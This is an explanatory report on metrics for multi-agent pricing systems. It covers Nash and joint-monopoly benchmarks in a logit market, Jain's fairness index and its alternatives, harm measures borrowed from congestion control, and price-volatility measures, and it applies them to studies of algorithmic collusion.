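# Fairness, Stability and Equilibrium Measures for Multi-Agent Pricing Systems

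## Sellers, prices and the reference market

A pricing agent is a program that repeatedly sets a seller's price and adjusts it based on the results. When several agents sell to the same buyers, each one's income depends on the others' prices, and revenue alone is a poor guide to how the market is working. Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, simulated markets of four sellers and found that the agents with the highest revenue also had the most volatile prices. Among markets where all four sellers used the same kind of agent, income was least evenly divided in those using the highest-revenue kind.

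Firms already use pricing programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have since adopted pricing tools built on generative AI (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024).

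### How pricing agents learn

Each period the agent observes something about the market, typically the last prices and its own sales, and sets a price. Buyers respond, and the agent receives a numerical reward, usually its profit or revenue for the period. It then updates its rule for choosing prices so that it more often picks prices that earned high rewards. Because it starts with no knowledge of demand, it also has to try prices that currently look bad; most designs do this at random, often at first and rarely later. The task is harder when rivals are learning at the same time, because a price's past reward is weak evidence of what it will earn once another seller has changed its behaviour. No theorem guarantees that several such learners will converge.

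The programs in the published tests fall into four families. Independent Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in the long run, given the current situation, and mostly picks the price with the highest estimate. "Independent" means each seller learns from its own results and treats its rivals as part of the environment. In the version that Calvano and colleagues tested, an agent chooses among 15 prices and remembers one period, so it must learn 3,375 estimates across 225 possible situations. At mid-range settings, two such agents took about 850,000 periods to settle. MADQN, one of the programs Hazenberg and colleagues tested, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network.

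Centrally trained actor-critic methods, commonly MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC, use two kinds of network. The actor sets a price using only the information available to its own seller. The critic evaluates the actor's choices using information about the whole market, and is needed only during training. QMIX is also trained centrally but has no actor. It combines the sellers' separate value estimates into one joint value.

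A seller that follows a fixed rule does not learn. It may add a constant markup to cost, or price a few per cent below its rivals' average.

A language model gets its goal in ordinary words. Fish and colleagues tell their model to maximise long-run profit and show it past prices and its own sales, but do not give it the demand function. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the model's only memory is a table of the last 20 rounds and two notes it writes to itself, each at most 40 words long.

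### The reference market

To judge any of these programs one needs a market simple enough to calculate the right answers in advance. Most researchers in this field use the one that Calvano and colleagues set up, and it is the reference market here. Two sellers each offer one product, which costs 1 per unit to supply. They set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same moment. The number of buyers is scaled to 1, so a seller's sales are the fraction of buyers it wins:

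q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and likewise for seller 2. Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of the product in money terms. The final 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing, which is always open to a buyer. The 0.25 reflects how much tastes differ between the two products; the smaller it is, the more buyers a small price cut pulls across.

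If both sellers charge 1.50, each exponential equals 7.39, and each seller gets 7.39/15.78, or 46.8%, of buyers. The remaining 6% buy nothing.

Revenue is price times sales, and profit is the margin (price minus unit cost) times sales. The two can move in opposite directions. If each seller starts at a price of 1.50 and seller 1 cuts to 1.40, its share rises to 56.8% and its revenue rises from 0.702 to 0.795, but its profit falls from 0.234 to 0.227. An agent would therefore learn to make this cut if its reward were revenue, but to avoid it if its reward were profit.

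### The one-shot Nash price

A seller's best response is the strategy that earns it the most, given the other sellers' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every seller plays a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own strategy. When the market runs only once, a strategy is a price, and the equilibrium price follows from one balancing condition.

Suppose seller 1 raises its price by a tiny amount d while seller 2 stands still. Seller 1 collects d more on each of its q sales, a gain of q × d. It also loses buyers. Under logit demand the loss is d × q(1 − q)/0.25 sales, and each lost sale costs it the margin p − 1. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel:

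q = (p − 1) × q(1 − q)/0.25, which rearranges to p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q)

In equilibrium both sellers satisfy this condition, and since they are identical they charge the same price. The share q depends on p, so we solve the equation by repeated substitution. At a price of 1.50, the share is 0.468 and the right-hand side is 1.470. Substituting 1.470 gives 1.473, and further substitutions don't change it. Garra (2026) gets 1.4729 from the same condition in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Nisan and Zerah (2026) note in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that this is the only equilibrium price when sellers can choose any price.

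This is the one-shot Nash price, and each seller earns about 0.223 at it. Anything higher is a supracompetitive price.

### The joint-monopoly price

Now give both products to one owner, who raises both prices together. A buyer who dislikes the increase can no longer escape to the other seller. The only way out is to buy nothing, so each product loses just d × q(1 − 2q)/0.25 sales. At 1.473 that is roughly a ninth of what a seller loses by going up alone. The balancing condition becomes

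p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2q)

At a trial price of 1.90, the right side of the equation is 1.996, so 1.90 is too low. At 1.95, the right side is 1.861, so 1.95 is too high. The two sides are equal at about 1.925, the joint-monopoly price, where each seller earns about 0.337.

| In the reference market | One-shot Nash price | Joint-monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Share of buyers per seller | 47.1% | 36.5% |
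| Buyers who buy nothing | 5.7% | 27.0% |
| Revenue per seller | 0.694 | 0.702 |
| Profit per seller | 0.223 | 0.337 |

Profit rises by half between the two columns, but revenue rises by only about 1%, so revenue alone barely distinguishes a competitive market from a perfect cartel. Removing the cost term from the two conditions gives the benchmark prices for sellers who maximize revenue, which are about 0.50 for competing sellers, half of what the product costs them, and about 1.73 for a single owner. Hazenberg and colleagues, who reward their agents for changes in revenue (less a penalty for large price moves), had to add a constraint that keeps prices above cost.

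Researchers place an observed price between the two benchmarks with the normalised price index, which some papers call the collusion index:

(average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The measure is 0 at the one-shot Nash price and 1 at the joint-monopoly price. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in this market and reported a mean of 0.668, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.775.

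Calvano and colleagues rescale profit in the same way, but the two versions can give different results. Profit falls below the Nash level when prices are too low, but also when they rise so far above the monopoly price of 1.925 that many buyers leave. Lee observed the second case in markets where every seller used the same small GPT model. Prices drifted above the monopoly level, and the sellers captured none of the extra profit available to a monopolist.

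Both benchmarks are specific to one market. With four sellers instead of two, Lee puts the Nash price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05. A price of 1.473, which is competitive with two sellers, is then above the Nash price and scores about 0.2 on the index.

### Repeated play

At a price of 1.925, each seller can earn more by cutting its price. If seller 2 stays at 1.925, seller 1's best response is about 1.66, which raises seller 1's profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and lowers seller 2's to 0.201. The high price is therefore not an equilibrium in a market that runs only once.

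Pricing agents meet again every period, so a strategy is a rule that sets the next price based on past prices, and one seller can respond to another's price cut. The harshest such rule is to charge 1.925 until any seller departs from that price, then charge 1.473 forever. A seller that undercuts a rival using this rule gains 0.074 once and loses about 0.115 in every later period. The later losses outweigh the gain when the discount factor, the weight a seller gives to a unit of profit next period relative to one now, is above about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold, and experiments with Q-learning in this market usually set the factor at 0.95. Two sellers using the rule can therefore hold the monopoly price in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, although that price is not an equilibrium of the game played once. A claim that prices are "at equilibrium" therefore needs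 to specify which game it refers to.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory describes which outcomes sellers can sustain but does not predict which one a learning process will reach. Different learners do reach different outcomes. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents captured 70 to 90% of the profit gap between the two benchmarks. Nisan and Zerah prove that another broad class of learners ends up close to 1.473 in markets of this type. These learners give up any price that has nearly always earned less than some alternative, so they never accept lower profit now for higher profit later. With language models, the wording of the prompt can change the result. Garra ran the same model under two prompts that both asked for maximum long-run profit. Under one, 76% of runs finished above the Nash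 price; under the other, which mentioned that a lower price can increase sales, 29% did.

### Whose interest, and which variation

The table's two columns also show why no single score can settle whether a market is working well for both sellers and buyers. The sellers earn the same as each other at 1.473 and at 1.925, so any measure of how evenly they share income is perfect at both prices. But buyers pay 31% more at the higher price, and over a quarter of them drop out.

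Jain's index, a score for how evenly a quantity is divided, compares sellers with each other. Total profit and the normalised price index describe the sellers as a group. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, describes the outcome for buyers. NashConv adds up what each seller could still gain if it alone changed its strategy, so it measures missed profit and does not directly reflect what buyers pay. Sellers' joint and relative interests can also diverge. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that opened with the highest price and kept the market expensive earned less than the two models that priced a few cents below it.

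Stability does not inherently benefit any particular group. A market whose price stays at 1.925 forever is perfectly stable, but buyers would be better off if it were not.

Stable prices are also not necessarily uniform. Price volatility is how much one seller's price moves over time, and price dispersion is how much sellers' prices differ at one time. Two sellers who move together between 1.50 and 1.90 have high volatility and no dispersion. If one stays at 1.50 and the other at 1.90, they have high dispersion and no volatility. At one representative setting, Calvano and colleagues found that 28% of sessions ended with both sellers at the same constant price, 37% with constant but different prices, and 36% with prices that moved in a cycle.

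Two benchmark studies report many of these scores together. Hazenberg and colleagues ran learning and rule-based sellers through two simulated years and measured revenue, Jain's index, price volatility, price convergence and their own version of closeness to equilibrium. Amma's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) compared four learning methods in a market of three sellers. It measured profit, how evenly the sellers shared it (in two ways) and price volatility, among other metrics. Its "training stability" is a separate measure of how much average profit differs from one training run to the next.

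## Jain's fairness index and the division of income among sellers

Both benchmark studies use Jain's index to score how evenly sellers share their income. For N sellers with incomes x₁ to x_N, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N × (x₁² + … + x_N²)]

Suppose four sellers earn 70, 10, 10 and 10. Their total income is 100, which squared is 10,000. The squares of their individual incomes add up to 5,200, and multiplying that by the number of sellers gives 20,800. J is therefore 10,000/20,800, or about 0.48. If each seller had earned 25, J would have been 1, the highest possible score. If one seller had earned everything, J would have been 0.25. The lowest possible score is always 1/N, so 0.5 is the worst possible score for two sellers but a middling one for four.

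Raj Jain and two colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation proposed the index in 1984 to measure how evenly a computer network shares its capacity among users. They found problems with the measures then in use. Variance depends on the unit. For allocations of 1, 3 and 5 dollars it is 4, but in cents it is 40,000. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) has no fixed upper limit, so a large value is hard to interpret. The ratio of the smallest allocation to the largest does not depend on the allocations in between, so it stays at 1/5 if the middle user gets 4 dollars instead of 3. Jain's index rises from 0.77 to 0.79 with that change. It is also the same in dollars and cents, and it never exceeds 1.

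### Reading a score

The inventors read J as a percentage. When k of N parties share equally and the rest get nothing, J is k/N. If 10 people out of 100 get 2 dollars each and the other 90 get nothing, J is 0.10, and the inventors call the scheme 10% fair and unfair to 90% of people. If 20 people get 1 dollar each, J is 0.20. The formula uses squares because they produce this result. A similar index built on cubes would give 0.01 when 10% of people share everything equally.

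Outside these all-or-nothing cases, J doesn't measure the percentage of sellers who earned something. The four sellers above score 0.48, which doesn't mean that 52% of them earned nothing. In a large population with exponentially distributed incomes, where many incomes are small and a few are large, J is 0.5 even if everyone earns something.

For any set of incomes, J also equals the average ratio of a seller's income to the "fair allocation mark", the inventors' term for the sum of the squared incomes divided by the sum of the incomes. Here the mark is 5,200/100, or 52. The top seller earns 1.35 times the mark, and the other three each earn 0.19 times the mark. The mark is well above the mean income of 25, so a seller earning 40 would be above average but still count as disadvantaged in the inventors' terms.

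J also has three equivalent forms that are often easier to use than the original. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N² turns it into the squared mean over the mean of the squares. The mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

J = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the coefficient of variation. In the example the mean is 25 and the variance 675, so CV² is 1.08 and J is 1/2.08. This form makes it clear how little the score moves near equality. A CV of 10% gives 0.99 and a CV of 20% still gives 0.96. Four sellers score 0.99 if one of them earns 25% more than each of the others. Hazenberg and colleagues call the 0.9896 of their rule-following sellers near-perfect fairness, but a gap of that size would produce the same score.

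Multiplying J by N gives an effective number of equal sharers. For incomes of 70, 10, 10 and 10, it is 4 × 0.48, or about 1.9, so the division is about as uneven as if two sellers split everything equally and two earned nothing. This number is easier to compare across markets of different sizes, because a J of 0.5 means one effective sharer in a market with two sellers but two in a market with four.

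The remaining form relates J to the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration from competition economics. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared market shares, here 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and it always equals 1/(N × J). Either index can therefore be calculated from the other if N is known, but they can give opposite impressions of the same market. Two sellers with equal shares have a Herfindahl index of 0.5, which indicates a concentrated market, and a J of 1, which indicates a perfectly even division of income. If two of four sellers go out of business and the survivors split the income evenly, J is 1 when N counts only the survivors and 0.5 when it still counts all four. A study in which sellers can fail needs to state which N it used.

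In Hazenberg and colleagues' simulations, four MADQN sellers had an average Jain's index of 0.5844 ± 0.1625. This average is equivalent to about 2.3 of the four sellers sharing all the income equally while the rest earn nothing, and the ± interval corresponds to about 1.7 to 3.0 sellers.

### How the score responds to changes in income

Moving income from a richer seller to a poorer one raises J as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. If the seller earning 70 gives 20 to one of the others, the incomes become 50, 30, 10 and 10, and J rises from 0.48 to 0.69. If it gives 60 instead, the two sellers swap incomes and J stays the same.

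Doubling every income leaves J unchanged, but adding the same amount to every income raises J because the gaps between sellers shrink relative to total income. Adding 10 to each seller's income raises J from 0.48 to 0.64.

The inventors also proved a lower bound for J that depends only on the ratio of the highest income to the lowest. If that ratio is K, J is at least 4K/(K + 1)². When no seller earns more than three times as much as any other, J is therefore at least 0.75, which is its exact value for incomes of 30, 10, 10 and 10. Conversely, in any market where J is 0.5844, the top seller earns at least 4.6 times as much as the bottom one.

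Jain's index, J, can mislead because it does not depend on how much the sellers earn in total. Suppose two sellers each earn 10, and a change in the market raises their incomes to 20 and 12. Both are better off, but J falls from 1 to 0.94, so anyone who selected pricing agents by J alone would reject the change. J is also 1 whenever the sellers earn equal incomes, whether each earns 1 or 100, and whether they compete or share a cartel's profit equally.

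### Sellers who take turns

The score also depends on the length of the period. If two sellers take turns earning all of the income, with the same total income each week, J is 0.5 in every week and 1 over any two consecutive weeks.

A milder version can happen in the reference market. If seller 1 charges 1.50 and seller 2 charges 1.90, their profits are 0.374 and 0.136, and J is 0.82. If they swap prices in the next period, each has earned 0.510 in total, and J calculated over both periods is 1. Price cycles are common enough for this to matter. At one setting, over a third of Calvano and colleagues' sessions ended in a cycle.

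Jain's index can legitimately be calculated for each period and then averaged, or calculated once from each seller's total revenue. The average measures how evenly sellers share income within each period, which matters to a small firm that can't survive a bad month. Using the totals shows whether any seller comes out ahead in the end. Hazenberg and colleagues define the index on each seller's revenue over the whole evaluation period, so sellers who took turns earning the most from week to week would not have pulled the score down to 0.5844.

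The same choice arises between simulation runs. If a different seller dominates in each run, the average J is low even though every seller earns the same in total across runs. A low average therefore shows that the learning process tends to produce a winner, but not that any particular seller has an advantage.

### Why losses break the index

Jain's index works only for incomes of zero or more. Its inventors stated this condition and said in 1984 that they were still investigating negative values. Revenue always meets the condition, but profit does not when a seller makes a loss.

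Amma applied the index to profit. For three sellers using MASAC, one of the actor-critic methods, average profit was slightly negative, at −0.007. The study reports a Jain's index of 0.17 and a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of −1.08. Both values are outside the range possible for non-negative incomes. With three sellers, Jain's index would be at least 1/3, and the Gini coefficient would lie between 0 (perfect equality) and 1. Amma describes the result as "poor fairness" and does not comment on the out-of-range values.

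The formulas produce numbers like these when losses outweigh gains. For example, profits of 7.1, −8 and −9.1 give a Jain index of 0.17 and a Gini coefficient of −1.08. Amma's figures summarise ten training runs, so the actual profits were probably different. The numerator of Jain's formula is the square of total profit, which shrinks towards zero as gains and losses cancel, while the squared profits in the denominator don't cancel. The Gini formula divides by total profit, so the coefficient is negative whenever the total is.

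The score of 0.17 therefore does not show how unevenly the MASAC sellers fared. Three sellers who each lose 5 score a perfect 1. Adding a constant to make every profit positive does not help, because the score then depends on the constant. Adding 10 to each of the three profits above gives 0.45, and adding 20 gives 0.84. Where losses are possible, it is safer to list each seller's profit or give the standard deviation of profits in currency units.

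### Choosing what to compare

Jain's index measures how far an allocation is from equality. Its inventors treated the choice of what people should have equal amounts of as a separate problem, which the formula does not address. In one of their network examples, all users' data travels along the same path, but each user may have a different amount in transit at once. Every user waits equally long for a response, so J for response time is 1. If some users may have three times as much data in transit as others, J for throughput can be as low as 0.75.

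For sellers, J is usually calculated from either revenue or profit. Hazenberg and colleagues use revenue. When the two sellers in the reference market charge 1.50 and 1.90, J is 0.74 for revenue but 0.82 for profit, because the cheaper seller sells far more units but earns less on each. Fixed costs, by contrast, lower J. If four sellers have 80, 20, 20 and 20 left after paying for their goods, J is 0.64. Once each has also paid a fee of 10, J is 0.48.

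Profit is closer than revenue to what an owner cares about. Revenue has the advantage of never being negative, but it can hide losses. Two sellers in the reference market who both charge 0.50 have equal revenue and score 1 on the index, even though they lose money on every sale.

Jain's index is harder to interpret when sellers differ from each other. Suppose seller 2's unit cost in the reference market is 1.20 instead of 1. The one-shot Nash prices become about 1.53 and 1.61, and the profits about 0.282 and 0.159. J for profit is then 0.93, although each seller is playing its best response and the whole gap in profit comes from the difference in costs. A score of 0.93 would therefore not count against pricing agents in this market.

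The inventors account for unequal entitlements by dividing each party's share by what it is entitled to before applying the formula. If one of two network users pays twice as much as the other, J should be 1 when that user gets two-thirds of the capacity. In later lecture slides, Jain recommends comparing each user's allocation with its optimal allocation. For pricing agents, a natural counterpart is to divide each seller's profit by its own one-shot Nash profit, which gives a score of 1 in the unequal-cost example.

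The analyst can also divide each seller's income by its capacity. Two hotels with 200 and 100 rooms that earn 20,000 and 10,000 a week score 0.90 on income and 1 on income per room. Before calculating the index, the analyst has to decide whether the larger hotel ought to earn twice as much. The formula can also be applied to the prices that different buyers pay, but it then measures how equal those prices are instead of how evenly income is divided among sellers.

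### Gini, Atkinson and entropy

Several other indices measure income inequality among sellers. The Gini coefficient adds the income gaps between all pairs of sellers, counting each pair once, and divides by N times total income. The Atkinson index, in its simplest form, is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. For both, 0 means equality and higher values mean more inequality. Entropy is −Σ s ln s, where s is a seller's share of total income. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of sellers, which is comparable with N × J.

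| Incomes of four sellers | Jain's index | N × J | Gini | Atkinson | Effective number from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 30, 10, 10, 10 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 0 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

Jain's index and the Gini coefficient are identical for the two lower rows, even though the markets are very different. In one, a single seller is ahead and the others still earn some income, while in the other, three sellers earn the same amount and one earns nothing. The Atkinson index reaches its maximum whenever any seller earns nothing, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. It is therefore more informative than Jain's index for someone worried about sellers being driven out of a market, although it cannot distinguish one failed seller from three.

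Hazenberg and colleagues also use the Gini coefficient in a measure that accounts for total income. They define social welfare as total revenue times (1 − Gini). When incomes rise from 10 and 10 to 20 and 12, this measure rises from 20 to 28, while Jain's index falls even though both sellers earn more. However, the name "social welfare" is too broad, because the formula includes only sellers' revenue.

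The difference between two fairness indices can depend heavily on the allocations being measured. Lan (2019), in *Fairness*, compares the allocations 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 100. By the ratio of smallest to largest, the first is 33 times as fair as the second. By Jain's index, with scores of 0.86 and 0.41, it is about twice as fair. So a claim that one type of agent is "twice as fair" as another means little unless the reader knows which index was used.

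Earlier work had already shown that many of these indices are related. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, began with five requirements for a fairness measure and worked out which formulas satisfy them:

- Continuity: a small change in the allocation causes only a small change in the score.
- Homogeneity: multiplying every allocation by a constant changes the score in a fixed way, or not at all.
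- Saturation: when a very large group shares equally, one more equal member makes almost no difference.
- Partition: the score of a whole group follows from the scores of its parts.
- Starvation: an even split between two parties scores at least as high as giving everything to one.

The formulas that satisfy these requirements form a family that includes both Jain's index and entropy. For measures that ignore the total, and for values of β below 1, the family has the form

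(s₁^(1−β) + … + s_N^(1−β))^(1/β)

where the s are the sellers' shares and β is a number the analyst chooses. Setting β to −1 gives N × J. As β approaches 0, the result approaches the effective number from entropy. For shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the formula gives about 1.4 effective sellers when β is very negative, 1.9 for Jain's index, 2.6 for entropy and nearly 4 as β approaches 1. The more negative β is, the more the largest seller dominates the result. Nothing in the five requirements singles out −1, so the choice of Jain's index over the rest of the family comes down to convenience and habit.

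Moving income from a richer seller to a poorer one never lowers the score under any member of the family, provided the poorer seller does not become the richer of the two. Two members of the family can rank a pair of divisions differently only when no series of such transfers leads from one division to the other, as with 30, 10, 10, 10 and 20, 20, 20, 0. In *Measuring fairness* (2011), Lan and Chiang extended the approach to allocations that vary over time, where taking turns matters.

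### Harm to incumbents as an alternative

Congestion control algorithms set how fast a computer sends data over a shared link. Some network researchers now reject Jain's index as a way to decide whether a new algorithm should be allowed onto a network that others already use. A marketplace faces a similar decision when a seller wants to introduce a new pricing agent.

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that equal sharing is the wrong test for a new congestion control algorithm. The test is too strict, since existing algorithms often don't share equally even with copies of themselves. It also makes sense only for things that people divide, such as capacity, and not for delay. Their most important objection for pricing is that the index doesn't show who gets the larger share. When a newcomer and an incumbent split a link 90 to 10, J is 0.61 regardless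 of which of them gets the 90, although the incumbent has reason to complain only if the newcomer gets it.

They propose measuring harm instead. If an incumbent achieves x on its own and y once the newcomer is present, the harm is (x − y)/x. For example, if a roommate's large download slows a video call from 15 to 10 megabits per second, the harm is 0.33. The newcomer is acceptable if it harms incumbents no more than they already harm each other.

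In the reference market, an incumbent that always charges 1.50 would earn 0.440 alone. It earns 0.234 next to a second seller that also charges 1.50, so the harm between incumbents is 0.47. A new agent that charges 1.40 reduces the incumbent's profit to 0.190, a harm of 0.57, and fails the test. A new agent that charges 1.60 leaves the incumbent with 0.277, a harm of 0.37, and passes. Jain's index for profit is 0.99 in both cases.

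The harm test clearly separates two situations that Jain's index does not, but the agent that fails the test is the one with the lower price. People who already use a network have a reasonable claim to protection from an aggressive newcomer, but established sellers have a much weaker claim to protection from a cheaper rival, because undercutting is how competition normally benefits buyers. A marketplace that adopted the harm test unchanged would shield incumbents from competition.

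The test also takes more work, because it requires a second experiment in which incumbents compete with each other. Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, examined whether the extra data is worth collecting. They ran pairs of algorithms against each other on a physical test network, at five link capacities and four delays, for five minutes each. Their fairness measure compared the incumbent's performance with the newcomer's, while their harm measure compared the incumbent's performance with its performance beside another incumbent.

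When Cubic, now the most widely used algorithm, competed with the older Reno, the two measures followed almost the same pattern for speed. Harm added information only when the researchers applied it to delay, where Cubic's effect on Reno was worse. The measures differed more when Google's BBR competed with Cubic. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the incumbents, because two Reno senders share a link quite evenly, while two Cubic senders share it less evenly. When incumbents already share evenly, comparing a newcomer with an equal split is nearly the same as comparing it with the status quo.

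They also used harm to compare one newcomer with another. In half of the cases, BBR took at least 1.6 times as much from Cubic as Cubic had taken from Reno. They concluded that harm is the more useful basis for deciding whether to deploy a new algorithm. The extra data is therefore most worth collecting where the existing sellers are already unequal, or where the concern is something other than income.

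The idea has since gained support. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quote guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, to consider whether a proposed algorithm could do more harm than earlier ones. They also give a measured example in which J does not show which algorithm is favoured. Three BBR senders competed with one Cubic sender under two sets of network conditions, and J was 0.8 both times, although Cubic dominated the link in one case and BBR in the other.

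They also found a weakness in the original harm measure. When a fourth sender joins three others and all share equally, each of the three loses 25%. When a third joins two, each of the two loses 33%, even though the newcomer again takes only an equal share. The researchers therefore subtract the loss that equal sharing would cause, and call the result relative harm. It was −0.2 when Cubic dominated and 0.2 when BBR did. Relative harm was also easier to predict. A program that estimates results for untested network conditions had an average error of 0.046 for relative harm and 0.136 for Jain's index.

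The measurement period greatly affected the results of these experiments. In one test of a newer version of BBR, a Cubic sender averaged 22.7 megabits per second over the full three minutes but only 4.2 after the competing senders had settled down. The same problem arises over longer periods with pricing agents, because a score that includes their early, mostly random prices is a poor measure of how they divide income once trained.

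Relative harm suits networks better than markets, because a link has a fixed capacity to divide, while total profit in a market depends on prices. A seller alone in the reference market would charge about 1.80 and earn 0.552. If a second seller arrives and both charge the one-shot Nash price, the first earns 0.223, a harm of 0.60. Equal sharing would predict a harm of 0.50, so relative harm is 0.10. If both charge the joint-monopoly price instead, the first seller earns 0.337 and relative harm is −0.11. A newcomer therefore counts as harmful if it competes but not if it joins a cartel.

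## Price volatility over time

Jain's index uses only sellers' incomes, so the same incomes give the same index whether prices stayed fixed or changed every week. Volatility measures describe these price changes. Several are in use, and they can rank the same sellers in opposite orders.

### Measuring movement

Let P_t be a seller's price in period t, with T periods in all. The mean absolute percentage change is the average size of a move from one period to the next, whatever its direction:

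mean change = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ |P_t − P_(t−1)| / P_(t−1)

The standard deviation of the price series measures how far prices typically lie from their average. The coefficient of variation divides this by the average price, which makes volatility comparable between cheap and expensive products.

Two simpler measures are the share of periods in which the price changes by more than a threshold and the largest single change. Hazenberg and colleagues set the threshold at 1%.

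| Price over 104 weeks | Mean change | Changes above 1% | Largest change | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1% every week, from 1.00 to 2.79 | 1.0% | none | 1% | 0.30 |
| Alternates between 1.00 and 1.10 | 9.5% | all | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1.00 for a year, then 1.50 for a year | 0.5% | 1 in 103 | 50% | 0.20 |

The alternating price is the most volatile of the three by mean change but the least volatile by the coefficient of variation. The rankings differ because the coefficient ignores the order of the prices. If the seller charged 1.00 throughout the first year and 1.10 throughout the second, the coefficient would still be 0.05, but the mean change would fall from 9.5% to 0.1%. Mean change therefore suits a buyer who wants to know how much the price is likely to change next week, while the coefficient suits someone asking how widely the price varied over the whole period.

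The threshold measure can miss a large price change that happens in small steps. The steadily rising price almost triples, but the measure records no changes because the price never moves more than 1% in a week. If the price rose 1.1% a week, the measure would record a change every week.

Market-share volatility measures how much each seller's share of total revenue changes, in percentage points. Suppose the two sellers in the reference market charge 1.50 and 1.90 and swap prices every period. Each seller's revenue share then alternates between about 80% and 20%. The average change between periods is 59 points, while the standard deviation is 30 points, so a reported figure needs to be accompanied by its formula. If both sellers instead charge 1.50 in one period and 1.90 in the next, their shares stay at 50% and market-share volatility is zero, although prices change by an average of 24%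 each period.

Hazenberg and colleagues don't define market-share volatility, and their price figures are also hard to interpret. Their formulas for "price volatility" and "adjustment magnitude" both calculate the mean absolute change, but one divides by T and the other by T − 1, a difference of about 1% over 104 weeks. Yet they report 0.085 and 0.036 for the same MADQN sellers, so at least one figure must come from a different calculation or different data. The rule-following sellers have both the lowest volatility and the lowest score on a separate "stability" measure, for which the study also gives no formula.

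### Effects of timing and measurement

Measured volatility depends on the recording interval. Recording prices every second week would make the alternating price look constant, and recording them every four weeks would increase the rising price's mean change from 1% to 4.1%. In the two benchmark studies, sellers set prices weekly (Hazenberg and colleagues' simulation) and monthly (Amma's), so an average change of 3% per step would mean much less volatile prices in Amma's market than in the other.

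The coefficient of variation also depends on the time window. A price that stays at 1.00 for one year and 1.50 for the next has a coefficient of 0.20 over the two years, but zero within each year.

Predictable seasonal changes also count as volatility unless the analyst removes them. A seller that charges 1.00 for most of each year and 1.20 in the last six weeks has a coefficient of 0.06, higher than that of the alternating price, even though buyers can predict the increase. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would show no change.

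In real sales data, price differences between buyers can look like price changes over time. Hazenberg and colleagues built their demand model from the records of a British giftware retailer, whose product prices had an average coefficient of variation of 0.39. But the retailer gave large discounts for bulk orders, and customers without an account paid 56% more on average. A product's recorded price could therefore vary from sale to sale even if the price list stayed the same.

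Learning agents also complicate the measurement of volatility because they try out prices at random. Suppose an agent has learned to charge 1.50 but charges 1.80 in a randomly chosen tenth of weeks. Its mean absolute price change from week to week is about 3.3%, all of it from these experiments.

Random experimentation probably affected the volatility results in Hazenberg and colleagues' 2025 benchmark. Their MADQN and QMIX agents begin by choosing entirely at random, and the probability of a random choice is multiplied by 0.995 after each simulated two-year episode, so it is still about 86% after 30 episodes. They average revenue over all 30 episodes. If they did the same for volatility, much of the movement they attribute to aggressive pricing may be experimentation. MADDPG agents experiment differently, by adding a small random amount to the price they have chosen, so some of the gap between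 agent types may come from that design choice.

Amma pauses training every 20 episodes and tests the agents with exploration switched off, which isolates what they have learned. Buyers would experience higher volatility if the agents kept experimenting, so a study of such a market should report volatility both with and without exploration.

### Steady prices as a benefit and as a warning

Steady prices help buyers plan. For example, a café owner who knows what coffee beans will cost next month can print a menu. Steady prices also make sales easier to forecast, so Hazenberg and colleagues treat low volatility as a merit. However, a seller that never changes its price learns nothing about how buyers would respond to a different one. Amma lists volatility under "competitiveness" and interprets a moderate amount as a sign of healthy competition.

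Competition authorities distrust very steady prices because they can be a sign of collusion. Authorities have historically relied on cartel members who confess in return for leniency. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications*, define a screen as a statistical test designed to detect conspiracies. With a screen, authorities can look for cartels without a confession. Early attempts at screening were discouraging. In the 1970s, a unit of the US Department of Justice investigated identical bids for government contracts for six years and found no conspiracies.

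The best-known variance screen comes from a study of a cartel that sold frozen perch to the US military. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) compares prices before and after the cartel collapsed in 1988. The average price fell by 16%, from 3.54 to 2.97 dollars a pound, while the coefficient of variation rose from 0.022 to 0.095. The coefficient of variation for the cost of fresh perch rose by only 42%, too little to explain the fourfold increase for prices.

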